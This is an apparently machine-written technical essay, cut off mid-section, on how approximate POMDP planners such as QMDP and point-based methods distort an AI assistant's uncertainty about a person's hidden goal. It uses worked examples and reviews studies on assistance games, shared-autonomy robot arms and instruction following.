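# How approximate belief planning distorts an AI's uncertainty about human goals

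## Planning for a person whose goal is hidden

An AI assistant rarely knows fully what the person it helps wants. An instruction may be ambiguous or leave out something the person took for granted, and sometimes the assistant has no instruction and can only watch what the person does. One way to design an assistant for these conditions is to treat the person's goal as a hidden variable. The assistant keeps a probability distribution over possible goals, updates it as the person speaks and acts, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that distribution.

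An assistant that gives real weight to the chance that it has the goal wrong has a reason to ask questions, put off steps it cannot undo and let the person overrule it, which makes this kind of uncertainty appealing for AI safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chat assistants on the preferences of human raters, gives them much less reason to do so. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that its focus on highly rated single responses discourages clarifying questions. However, exact planning with a distribution over goals takes too much computation for all but small problems. Working systems therefore approximate it, and an approximation can keep the distribution but remove the assistant's reason to ask questions.

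### Beliefs and the Bellman equation

The standard mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the formulation of Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate payoff. The observation function O(s′, a, z) gives the probability of observing z when action a has led to s′. The planner never sees the state itself. It could base each choice on its whole history of actions and observations, but the history keeps growing, and a probability distribution over states, the belief b, can replace it without loss. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

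$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,z)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the only hidden thing is a goal that never changes, the new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observation under that goal.

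Take an assistant whose user has one of two goals, A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. The assistant has five actions.

| Action | Payoff if the goal is A | Payoff if the goal is B | Expected immediate payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act for A (ends the task) | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Act for B (ends the task) | −20 | 10 | −11 |
| Stop (ends the task) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user (task continues) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
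| Wait (task continues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user's answer to a question is right 85% of the time. Waiting carries no penalty and provides no information. Because the penalty for a mistake is twice the reward for a success, acting for A is better than stopping only when the probability of A is above two thirds, and acting for B is better than stopping only when that probability is below one third.

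Going by immediate payoffs alone, the assistant should act for A at once and expect 1. To see what a question is worth, the planner has to look past the question to the choice that follows it, and the Bellman equation does this for every belief:

$$V(b) = \max_{a}\Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{z} \Pr(z \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,z})\Big]$$

Here V(b) is the highest expected reward obtainable from belief b, R(b, a) is the immediate reward averaged over the belief, and b with the subscripts a and z is the belief after taking a and observing z. The discount factor γ is 0.95 in the example, so a reward counts for 95% as much if it comes one step later.

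Suppose the assistant asks once and then acts. The answer is "A" with probability 0.64 (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15). In that case, the probability of goal A rises to 0.93, and acting for A is worth about 7.9. The answer is "B" with probability 0.36, in which case the probability of goal A falls to 0.29, and acting for B is worth 1.25. The expected value over the two answers is 5.5. Discounting reduces this to 5.2, and subtracting 1 for asking the question leaves about 4.2, compared with 1 for acting at once.

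An exact planner can do better than 4.2 if it may repeat the question and the user's errors are independent. After a first answer of "B", the two goals are still close enough in probability that asking again is better than acting. The best policy acts for A once "A" answers lead by one and for B once "B" answers lead by two. Its expected value is about 5.8.

### The value of information

The value of information is the increase in expected reward from getting an observation before choosing rather than after. In the example, an immediate answer with no penalty for asking would raise the assistant's expected reward from 1 to 5.5, so its value is 4.5. The penalty and the delay reduce that gain by about 1.3, which leaves asking with an expected reward about 3.2 higher than acting without asking.

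Free information never has negative value for an exact planner, because the planner can always ignore it and act as it would have without it. The same fact has a geometric form that matters for the approximations. Any fixed plan has some expected reward under each goal (planning researchers call the list of these rewards an alpha-vector), so its overall expected reward is a straight-line function of the belief. The optimal value at each belief is the highest of these lines, which makes it a convex function, one that bends upward. The beliefs that can follow an observation, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the belief before it. For example, if the belief moves to 0.93 with probability 0.64 and to 0.29 with probability 0.36, the average is about 0.70, the starting belief. Because the optimal value is convex, the average of the values at those later beliefs is at least the value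 at the starting belief.

The guarantee applies only to free observations, meaning those that have no price, cause no delay, and don't affect the person. It also holds only in expectation, under the planner's own model. In about one case in ten, the user has goal A but answers "B", and an assistant that asks once and follows the answer then loses 20, when it would have earned 10 by acting at once. If users answered correctly only half the time, an assistant following the calculation would ask a worthless question and then take an unjustified action. That error would come from the model of the person, not from the planning.

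A question has no value when no possible answer would change the assistant's choice. If the probability of A is above about 0.92, a single "B" still leaves A more than two thirds probable, so the assistant acts for A whatever it hears. Once the penalty and delay of asking are included, a single question is better than acting immediately only if the likelier goal has a probability below roughly 0.85. An error that pushes the belief above that point therefore stops the assistant from asking, even if its planning afterwards is flawless.

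### Assistance games

Real people choose what to say and show partly based on how they expect the assistant to interpret it, whereas the user in the example is little more than an instrument with a known error rate. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the person as a second player in a game, now often called an assistance game. The game has world states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, and a reward function with a parameter θ that represents the human's goal. Both players know the prior distribution over θ, but only the human sees its value. Both receive the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

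Games in which several cooperating players hold private information are in general far harder than POMDPs. The general class is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), and the known algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. An assistance game avoids this difficulty because the only private information is the human's goal θ, which the human learns once, at the start. The game can be recast as a problem for a coordinator who sees what both players can see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal. The coordinator then uses the human's action as evidence to update a belief about θ. This makes the coordinator's problem an ordinary single-agent POMDP, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it has no more hidden states than the number of world states times the number of possible values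 of θ. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about θ.

The reduction enlarges the action space. With n possible goals and m human actions, the coordinator must choose among mⁿ rules for the human alone. The reduction also assumes that both players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program a real human in this way.

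The problem is simpler if we assume the human follows a fixed policy, which gives a distribution over the human's actions for each world state and each θ. The robot then looks for its best response to that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call this problem an assistance POMDP. The goal is part of the hidden state, the human's actions are observations, and only the robot plans. The two-goal example is an assistance POMDP.

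The simpler problem leaves out teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, after which a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The human's relative preference for paperclips is θ. A human who ignores the robot makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, but in the optimal joint solution she does so for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. At θ = 0.49, her one of each is worth 1.00, slightly less than the 1.02 she would get from two staples. The robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50, whereas two staples would have led it to make 90 staples, worth 45.9. A robot that models her as ignoring it will misinterpret such a demonstration, however well it plans.

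A result in the same work shows where approximations can do damage. When the reward function is linear in θ and the robot has to act alone, with no further evidence about θ to come, its best policy is to maximise reward for the mean of its belief. A planner can then replace the whole distribution with its mean and lose nothing. The spread of the belief therefore affects decisions only through what the robot may still learn. If the two-goal assistant could not ask, it would choose the action with the highest expected payoff in the table.

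### Overconfidence, premature commitment and lost information gathering

An approximate planner can depart from the exact one in three ways that affect the person it serves. Overconfidence is a belief more certain than the evidence and the model warrant, whether the planner stores that belief or only uses it inside its search. Premature commitment is taking a hard-to-reverse action when an exact planner with the same model would wait, ask or defer. Lost information gathering is failing to take an informative action that the exact planner would take despite the reward it gives up. These often occur together. If an assistant's probability that the person wants A drifts from the warranted 0.7 to 0.95, it acts for A without asking, expecting a reward of 8.5 but receiving 1 on average.

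Each can also occur alone. Suppose the assistant's belief in A drifts only to 0.8. The assistant still asks. After an "A" it correctly acts for A. After a "B" its belief in A is 0.41 instead of 0.29, so with no further question allowed, it stops instead of acting for B. This lowers its expected reward by about 0.4, even though it has skipped no question and taken no rash action.

Suppose the assistant correctly assigns goal A a probability of 0.7 but waits at every step. It harms nobody and may look cautious, but it scores 0 when asking one question would have been worth 4.2. If it instead compares only the three actions that end the task, it acts for A immediately, so it commits too early and never asks the question, even though its belief is correct. Auditing the stored probabilities, for instance by checking that goals rated at 70% turn out to be the true ones 70% of the time, would detect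 neither failure. Detecting them requires comparing the assistant's actions with those of a better planner.

An assistant with no question to ask can still commit too early, but only if information about the goal will arrive by itself. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the human states the true reward function at some later time, and the assistant can learn nothing before then. They prove that the best policy until that moment trades off the average reward over the possible goals against the ability to achieve a wide range of them once the true one is known. If the assistant in the two-goal example had no question to ask, but the user were going to state the goal without error after one step, waiting would be worth 9.5 and acting at once would still be worth 1.

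Turner and colleagues also measured the benefit of keeping options open in two small grid worlds, where the agent's goal was corrected at step ten. They compared an agent that only pursued its given reward with one that was also penalised for changing its ability to attain other, randomly drawn rewards. In the grid world where the agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, the penalised agent did better for 780 of 1,000 random true goals. In the other, where the side effect to avoid was bumping into a moving person, it did better for 493, no more than chance, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The harm from committing early seems to depend on the environment and on which goals are plausible.

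Deferring to a person has the same structure as asking them a question, since it leaves the decision to someone with better information. The off-switch game, a model of an AI that can let a human shut it down, depends on the human having that better information.

### Why planners approximate

The two-goal example takes a page of arithmetic, but the work grows quickly as the solver looks further ahead. To look ahead one more step, an exact solver builds new plans from the ones it already has, choosing a first action and then an existing plan to follow after each possible observation. Ross and colleagues give an upper bound of |A| × n^|Z| new plans from n existing ones, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of observations. With five actions and two possible observations, 5 plans can become up to 125 after one step and up to 78,125 after two. Solvers discard the plans that are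 never best, which helps a great deal in small problems, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

A better exact algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Planning takes polynomial time when the state is visible, but in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that the partially observed version (POMDPs) is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP, so a fast algorithm for POMDPs would also solve every problem in NP quickly. They also showed that, most likely, no amount of computation in advance would make it possible to carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory as events unfold. These results apply to a finite number of steps. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

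Settling for a nearly optimal plan does not help in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed fraction of the optimum when policies may use the whole history of observations. They note that a fast algorithm may still be close to optimal on many POMDPs, including the ones people care about, but it cannot come with a guarantee that covers them all. The quality of an approximation therefore mostly has to be tested by experiment, one kind of problem at a time.

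*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proves that planning for a person with a hidden goal is hard in the worst case, even though the world is visible, the goal never changes and the person's policy is fixed. These problems are PSPACE-complete even when every action has only one possible outcome, whereas general POMDPs with that restriction are only NP-complete. The proof encodes a logical formula in an episode of assistance. The possible goals are the clauses, the person's random moves set half of the variables, the assistant sets the others, and a policy with a perfect expected score exists only if the formula is true.

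Fern and colleagues describe such cases as "quite pathological", because the person's behaviour reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also identify a much easier class of problems, in which the person accepts help whenever it is useful and can otherwise ignore it without loss. In these problems, a simple short-sighted assistant does worse than one that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. The two-goal example falls outside this class because acting on the wrong goal scores −20, as does any problem where the assistant's mistakes are hard to undo.

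*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies an online version of the assistance game, played over many separate rounds. In each round the human sees a preference and takes one action, the assistant sees that action and responds with one of its own, and both collect the reward. The preference may change between rounds, but not in response to how the two have played. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for the human and one for the assistant. They give efficient learning algorithms that approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of that benchmark. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can approach a larger fraction, at a rate polynomial in the size of the game, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist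 for every problem in NP.

The problem is computationally hard because the human and the assistant must invent a code. In the proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's action serves only as a signal, and there are fewer signals than preferences. To design the best code, the pair must choose a limited number of assistant actions that together satisfy as many preferences as possible, which is a classic covering problem with the same 63% limit. If the human's policy is already fixed, the assistant can pick the response with the highest expected reward for each human action in polynomial time. The theorem covers the joint choice of both policies in one-shot rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work the case of an assistant that plans many steps ahead for one person with one lasting goal. For that assistant, with the person's policy fixed, the worst-case bound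 is the one from Fern and colleagues.

The number of possible goals alone can force an approximation well before these worst cases arise. Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than twenty possible goals. In the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, an assistant helps a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world without having seen the design, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. No computer can store a separate probability for each of them, so the assistant has to approximate its belief before it starts planning.

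## Planners that assume the goal will soon be known

An assistant can keep an exact belief over a short list of possible goals, but it still has to plan for how that belief could change. QMDP, an approximation that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, skips this planning by scoring every action as if the hidden state will become fully visible immediately afterwards. Researchers who build robots that share control with a person often call the same method hindsight optimization.

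### An average of fully informed values

An assistant that knew the goal would face an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden. Let V_g(x) be the highest expected reward it could get for goal g from world state x, and let Q_g(x, a) be its expected reward if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. QMDP averages these informed values over the belief:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{g} b(g)\,Q_g(x,a), \qquad Q_g(x,a) = R_g(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x,a,x')\,V_g(x')$$

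The assistant takes the action with the highest average, sees what happens, updates its belief with Bayes' rule and repeats the calculation. Computing the informed values requires only ordinary planning, once per goal. As Ross and colleagues explain, this produces a single alpha-vector for each action, so the number of plans does not grow as the planner looks further ahead.

The QMDP average treats the present action correctly, since the same action has to serve every goal. For later steps, each V_g is the value of the best plan for goal g, so the average is calculated as if the assistant could follow a different plan for each goal before learning which goal is the true one. A real assistant must follow one plan until the evidence distinguishes the goals. Separate plans earn at least as much on average as the best shared plan, so the QMDP value is an upper bound on the true value.

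The same assumption removes the planner's reason to gather information. The planner evaluates every action that keeps the task open as if the goal will be known with certainty one step later, whether or not it asks. Asking a question therefore gets no extra credit for the information it provides, and its value differs from that of waiting only by the penalty for asking.

### The two-goal assistant waits

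In the two-goal example, an assistant that knew the goal would act on it at once and earn 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner therefore values any action that keeps the task open at its immediate payoff plus 9.5.

| Action | Informed value if the goal is A | Informed value if the goal is B | QMDP score | QMDP score if waiting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act for A | 10 | −20 | 1 | 1 |
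| Act for B | −20 | 10 | −11 | −11 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The assistant waits. Waiting provides no information, so its belief is still 0.7 at the next step, the scores are the same, and the assistant waits again. It expects 9.5 at every step but never earns anything. The exact planner asks and then acts, which is worth about 5.8.

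The assistant's stored belief stays correct, but QMDP scores each action as if the goal will be known for certain after one step. Here, that overconfidence makes the assistant delay forever. It would act for A only if the probability of A rose above 0.983, which is more certainty than the exact planner requires. QMDP is similarly cautious about every action that ends the task. It scores these actions correctly and never scores the alternatives too low, so whenever it chooses one, an exact planner would too.

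Steps that are hard to undo but don't end the task have no such protection, because QMDP also overrates what follows them. Suppose waiting carries a penalty of 2, and the assistant can also make a penalty-free preparation for A that permanently lowers the payoff of succeeding at B from 10 to 8. The preparation has no benefit, and an exact planner would ask first. QMDP scores the preparation 8.9 and asking 8.5, so the assistant prepares for A without asking first.

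Without that extra option, a waiting cost of 2 is enough to make the assistant ask, as the last column of the table shows, because a question is now the lowest-cost way to keep the task open for another step. The quality of the answers doesn't affect this decision, so if users answered at random, the assistant would keep asking forever, at a total discounted cost of 20. When users are right 85% of the time, it does eventually act, but it acts for A only when "A" answers lead by two and for B only when "B" answers lead by three. Both leads are one more than the best policy requires, and the assistant's expected reward is about 5.2 instead of 5.8.

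The fast informed bound, a refinement by Hauskrecht that Ross and colleagues describe, does not help with this problem. It takes some account of what each action lets the planner observe by allowing the follow-up action to depend on the observation, but it still chooses that follow-up separately for each present hidden state. This can lower the bound when the hidden state changes at random. If the only hidden thing is a goal that never changes, however, the present hidden state already determines the goal, and the best follow-up is the one that suits that goal, whatever the planner observes. The fast informed bound then equals the QMDP value, so the two-goal assistant still waits.

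### Which informative actions the formula rules out

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, look for a way to identify problems unsuited to these planners before anyone builds one. They define an informative action as one that changes only the belief and that would never be part of an optimal plan if the state were known. If the information from such an action would add more expected reward than taking the action gives up, they argue, QMDP and related planners will still never take it and will lose at least the difference. A designer could look for such actions without solving the full problem.

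The definition is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine what QMDP will do. Asking meets the definition in the two-goal example, yet QMDP still asks once the penalty for waiting is 2, because an action can be second best under every goal and still have the best average. The same thing happens in Arora and colleagues' main example, a version of the standard tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of 0, and opening the other gives 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position without error. Arora and colleagues conclude that a QMDP planner opens a door without listening, for a true expected reward of 50. But if opening a door ends the game, as their figures imply, the QMDP score is 50 for either door and 99 for listening, so the planner listens.

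The stated size of the loss is also a problem. Arora and colleagues measure the value of information against the optimal value of the current belief, which already includes the option of gathering the information. By that measure, the gain from an informative action can never exceed the reward given up to take it. The theorem makes sense if the comparison is with the best plan that does not use the action.

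A stricter test is whether some other action, or a random mixture of other actions, scores at least as well as the informative action under every goal. If so, QMDP has no reason to choose the informative action at any belief. Asking is ruled out by this test when waiting is free. The second illustration in the same work also meets the test. A drone starts at the centre of a three-by-three grid and looks for a car. Entering the car's cell gives a reward of 100, any other move subtracts 1, and climbing for an overview subtracts 2 and shows where the car is. If the car is equally likely to be in each of the eight outer cells, the QMDP score is 98 for moving in any direction and 97.5 for climbing. The drone therefore moves without climbing first, although its first move has only a one in eight chance of finding the car.

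Here the error leads the drone to act instead of delay. The drone can make apparent progress at a smaller penalty than looking, and QMDP evaluates that progress as if it also provided the information the drone would get by looking.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

QMDP does much better if the person reveals the goal without being asked. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested it in that setting with real users in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). In two of their three studies, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of several objects, and the robot adds its own movement to the person's. The robot keeps a belief over which object is the goal. In its model of the user, a sequence of inputs becomes exponentially less likely as its cost for the goal rises, so each push of the joystick shifts probability towards the objects it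 helps the arm reach. The robot then moves to reduce the expected remaining cost, repeating the calculation 50 times a second.

If one movement brings the hand closer to all the likely objects, the robot makes that movement even if no object is much more likely than the others. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot lets the user steer. The rival method, which Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act, gives no help until it can predict a single goal with confidence.

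In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with QMDP than with the rival method (p = 0.006) and moved the joystick less (p = 0.021). But they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (the rival method) to 7 (QMDP), their average preference was 2.9, although with so few people the difference from neutral was not significant.

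The second study used a harder task, in which people positioned a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to switch between modes. The analysis covers 22 people, who also tried the arm with no assistance and with full autonomy. The rival method's predictor was not confident about the goal for 69% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident. With QMDP, the whole positioning task took 18.5 seconds on average. Users succeeded more often with QMDP than with the rival method, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0498), and they ranked QMDP higher (p = 0.006). Eight users never switched modes.

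The third study showed that committing early to a prediction can lead to collisions. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The early-committing robot predicted the person's next box, chose a different one as soon as its confidence reached 50%, and did not reconsider. The QMDP robot kept revising. Collisions occurred in 8 of 26 trials with the early-committing robot and in none with the QMDP robot. The whole task took longer with the QMDP robot, 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6, partly because the other robot could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a box.

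These studies show that QMDP is better than committing to a single guess, but they don't compare it with a planner that gathers information deliberately. Javdani and colleagues justify choosing QMDP over such a planner with an argument first published in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015). They argue that users give input all the time, so the robot learns the goal without seeking it out, and that QMDP is fast enough to respond immediately. Deliberate information gathering would also annoy users, they argue, since the robot might pull the arm to a place where the user's next move would best distinguish the goals.

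The claim about constant input is only partly true of the experiments. In the feeding study, many users gave little input until the fork was close to all three bites, and some users in the grasping study learned to let the robot do most of the work. The belief does not change while the user does nothing. Javdani and colleagues also compute the informed values as if the user stops giving input and the robot finishes the task alone. QMDP needs information to arrive before the choice between goals matters. It could succeed in these studies because the early movements were useful for every goal, and users became active when the goals began to require different movements.

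The robot also had little opportunity to do anything irreversible. In the grasping study the user pressed the button that closed the hand, and in the feeding study the robot speared the food only when the user told it to. The user therefore controlled the step that a robot mistaken about the goal could have taken too early.

Javdani and colleagues support the claim that questions annoy people by citing earlier research in which people disliked being treated as a source of answers. They did not measure annoyance in their own studies. A planner that can value information can include annoyance as a penalty and ask only when the answer is worth it, while a QMDP planner would avoid important and trivial questions alike whenever an action with a smaller penalty is available.

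One failure in the feeding study had a different cause. When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place despite the user's corrections. The robot's set of possible goals did not include the true position, so a better planner with the same model could have made the same mistake.

### Following ambiguous instructions

An assistant can also learn a lot from spoken instructions before it has to act. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that interprets instructions together with the person's actions. CLIPS assumes the person makes a plan for both of them and then mentions part of it, for instance by saying "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. It uses a language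 model to estimate how likely the sentence is under each possible plan, and combines this with the person's movements using Bayes' rule. It then chooses its own actions using QMDP.

In 30 problems in a grid world with locked doors, keys and four coloured gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants who judged the same kinds of scene. Of the keys and doors it chose, 97% were right, compared with 83% for the participants. An assistant that followed the instruction literally and as efficiently as possible needed plans about 1.55 times as long.

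Some of this success comes from hedging, which QMDP handles well. In one problem, the person asks the assistant to open a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person may want, since that action has a good informed value under either goal. An assistant that planned only for its best guess of the goal would have no reason to prefer that door.

The experiments could not show any loss from failing to ask questions, because CLIPS could not ask them and its belief was fixed after the instruction and the movements that preceded it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the belief partly to match what the human judges had seen, but the planning formula still assumed that the assistant would know the goal after one more step. They acknowledge the limitation, writing that confused people ask questions and that an assistant must plan over its possible future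 beliefs to do the same.

Both this work and the robot studies guard against a source of overconfidence unrelated to QMDP. An assistant that treats its own actions as evidence about the person can become more confident in a goal without learning anything new. For example, a robot might move towards the cup because the cup seems likely, then read the arm's movement as a sign that the user wants the cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief from the user's inputs alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do the equivalent, because a CLIPS assistant that had not yet moved might otherwise infer that the person had a goal that required no help. With this precaution the belief can remain accurate, and any failure to ask questions then comes from the planner.

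### Searching from particles

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) shows how much of the problem remains when a planner adds some search. Its algorithm represents the belief as a set of particles, each a possible hidden state. It looks d steps ahead through the beliefs that could follow, then uses QMDP to value the beliefs where the search stops. At depth 0 it does not search over beliefs, so it is the same as QMDP.

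Tan and Xu also use depth 0 in all their deep reinforcement learning experiments. Each simulation starts from one particle and continues as a sequence of fully specified states, so it doesn't represent what the agent has yet to learn. One test environment, based on the physical activity programme HeartSteps, lets the learner measure a hidden quantity but penalises it for doing so. Tan and Xu ran their algorithm there in a mode that never takes this measurement.

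A small test problem shows that the blindness carries over. One of two hidden contexts applies at any time, and it rarely changes. Two actions reveal nothing about the context, and each earns a reward of 1 if it matches the context. A third action earns no reward but senses the context with a certain accuracy. The table gives Tan and Xu's calculations of the average reward per step, weighted by the discount factor of 0.9.

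| Accuracy of sensing | Depth 0 (QMDP) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| 85% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.798 |

At depths 0 and 1 the planner never senses, even when sensing is 95% accurate, and does no better than guessing. Deeper search fixes this if the information is good enough and the planner runs enough simulations. In a sampled version of the problem, a depth-2 search with 6,144 simulated steps per decision averaged a return of 7.30, close to the optimum of 7.45. A depth-3 search with 2,304 steps had a return of 5.69, hardly better than QMDP.

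Tan and Xu prove that the error in the planner's values is at most γ^(d+1) Ξ / (1 − γ), where Ξ is the largest gap, over all beliefs, between the average informed value and the best QMDP score. Each extra step of search multiplies the bound by the discount factor γ, so the bound shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1. In the two-goal example, Ξ is only 0.5, the difference between 10 and 9.5, but the bound at depth 0 is 9.5. An exact search of this kind must go ten steps deep in that example before the assistant prefers asking to waiting. At any smaller depth, waiting still looks better because the planner assumes that the assistant will learn the goal at the edge of the search without asking. A different kind of tree search, which samples a goal and lets the simulated assistant act on it, converges to the QMDP values, so running it longer does not remove the error.

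QMDP does match the optimal policy on another of their test problems, a variant of the tiger problem where both score 4.586. Every action in this variant, including opening a door, brings an observation that is right 85% of the time, so the agent gets information whatever it does, much as it did from the joystick.

Tan and Xu bound the loss from following QMDP when a hidden context stays the same throughout an episode, which is the closest match to a person with a lasting goal. The bound is 4γV_max ρ / (1 − γ)², where V_max is the largest informed value and ρ is the probability of misidentifying the context from the history so far. The loss vanishes as the context becomes identifiable, but the history depends on what the assistant does. The two-goal assistant waits, so its history contains no evidence about the goal and ρ stays at 0.3. The bound is then 4,560 in a task worth at most 10. Their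 main theorem, which covers learning and planning together, does not apply to a lasting goal. It assumes that the hidden state keeps mixing, so that every state has some chance of leading to the same later states, and a goal that never changes violates this.

### When short-sighted assistance is cheap

In some assistance games, the person's first move reveals the goal completely, so the QMDP assumption holds exactly. The entropy bound of Fern and colleagues provides a more general guarantee. It derives from a result by Fern and Tadepalli about assistants whose suggestions the person can accept or reject.

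A counting argument shows where the entropy comes from in the simplest case. Suppose the assistant knows the one action the person would take next for each goal. It suggests the action with the highest total probability over the goals that are still possible. If the suggestion is right, the person accepts it with no effort. If it is wrong, the person ignores it and spends one unit of effort taking their own action, which the assistant sees.

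After a rejection, the goals that remain possible are those that call for the action the person actually took. Their total probability was no higher than that of the goals behind the rejected suggestion, so it was at most half of the total. Each rejection therefore cuts the remaining probability at least in half. The true goal always remains, so if its initial probability is p, there can be at most log₂(1/p) rejections. The average of this number over all goals is the entropy:

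$$\text{expected rejections} \le \sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}$$

With a thousand equally likely goals, the greedy assistant has fewer than ten suggestions rejected on average, no matter how long the task lasts. This is its loss relative to an assistant that knows the goal from the start, so its loss relative to an exact planner with the same uncertainty can be no larger. QMDP makes the same choices as the greedy assistant here. An informed assistant would never have a suggestion rejected, so the QMDP score of a suggestion is minus the probability that the person rejects it now.

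The argument needs all of its conditions. The person must be free to ignore a wrong suggestion and must act after rejecting it, and the assistant must see that action and know which goals it fits. If the person sometimes acts by mistake, a single error could rule out the true goal. An assistant that can wait without penalty while the person does nothing gets no evidence. This and the penalty of 20 are two reasons the bound does not cover the two-goal example.

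## Planners that compute values at selected beliefs

QMDP assigns no benefit to asking a question because it never considers the beliefs an assistant might hold after an answer. A point-based planner can consider some of those beliefs. It computes a plan for each belief in a chosen set and reuses those plans at every other belief. The planner can calculate what a question is worth if the set includes the beliefs that follow an answer. Otherwise, the assistant may act when it should ask.

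These planners approximate only the policy. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, assume that the agent can compute its belief accurately. Their reason is that a robot can easily update a belief over a million states, while finding an optimal policy exactly seems infeasible beyond a few dozen. The planner usually finishes before the task begins, and the agent then tracks its belief separately with Bayes' rule. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (2024), which plans exploratory drilling, also computes a new plan after every real measurement. In the two-goal example, separate tracking keeps the assistant's probability for goal A at the correct 0.7, so any distortion is in how the assistant acts on it.

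### One backup, step by step

An alpha-vector lists the expected reward of one plan under each goal. In the two-goal example, "act for A" has the vector (10, −20) and "act for B" has (−20, 10). The plan "ask once, then follow the answer" has (4.2, 4.2). Its two entries are equal because the answer is right 85% of the time under either goal. A plan's value at a belief is the average of its vector's entries, weighted by the probabilities of the goals.

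A point-based planner improves its collection of plans with an operation called a backup, which it applies to one stored belief b at a time:

1. For each action and each possible observation, it calculates the belief that would follow and finds the existing plan with the highest value there.
2. For each action a, it joins these choices into a new plan, "take a, then follow the plan chosen for whatever you observe", and calculates the new plan's reward in every hidden state:

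$$\alpha_a(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z}\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,z)\,\alpha_{a,z}(s')$$

3. It keeps the new plan with the highest value at b and discards the rest.

Here α with the subscripts a and z is the vector of the plan chosen in the first step. An exact solver would build a new plan from every combination of follow-up plans. The backup keeps at most one plan per stored belief, so a round of backups takes polynomial time. Because each vector gives its plan's value in every hidden state, the planner can also evaluate the plan at beliefs it never stored. The first step is the weak point because it can choose only among plans already in the collection.

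### How a single stored belief removes the question

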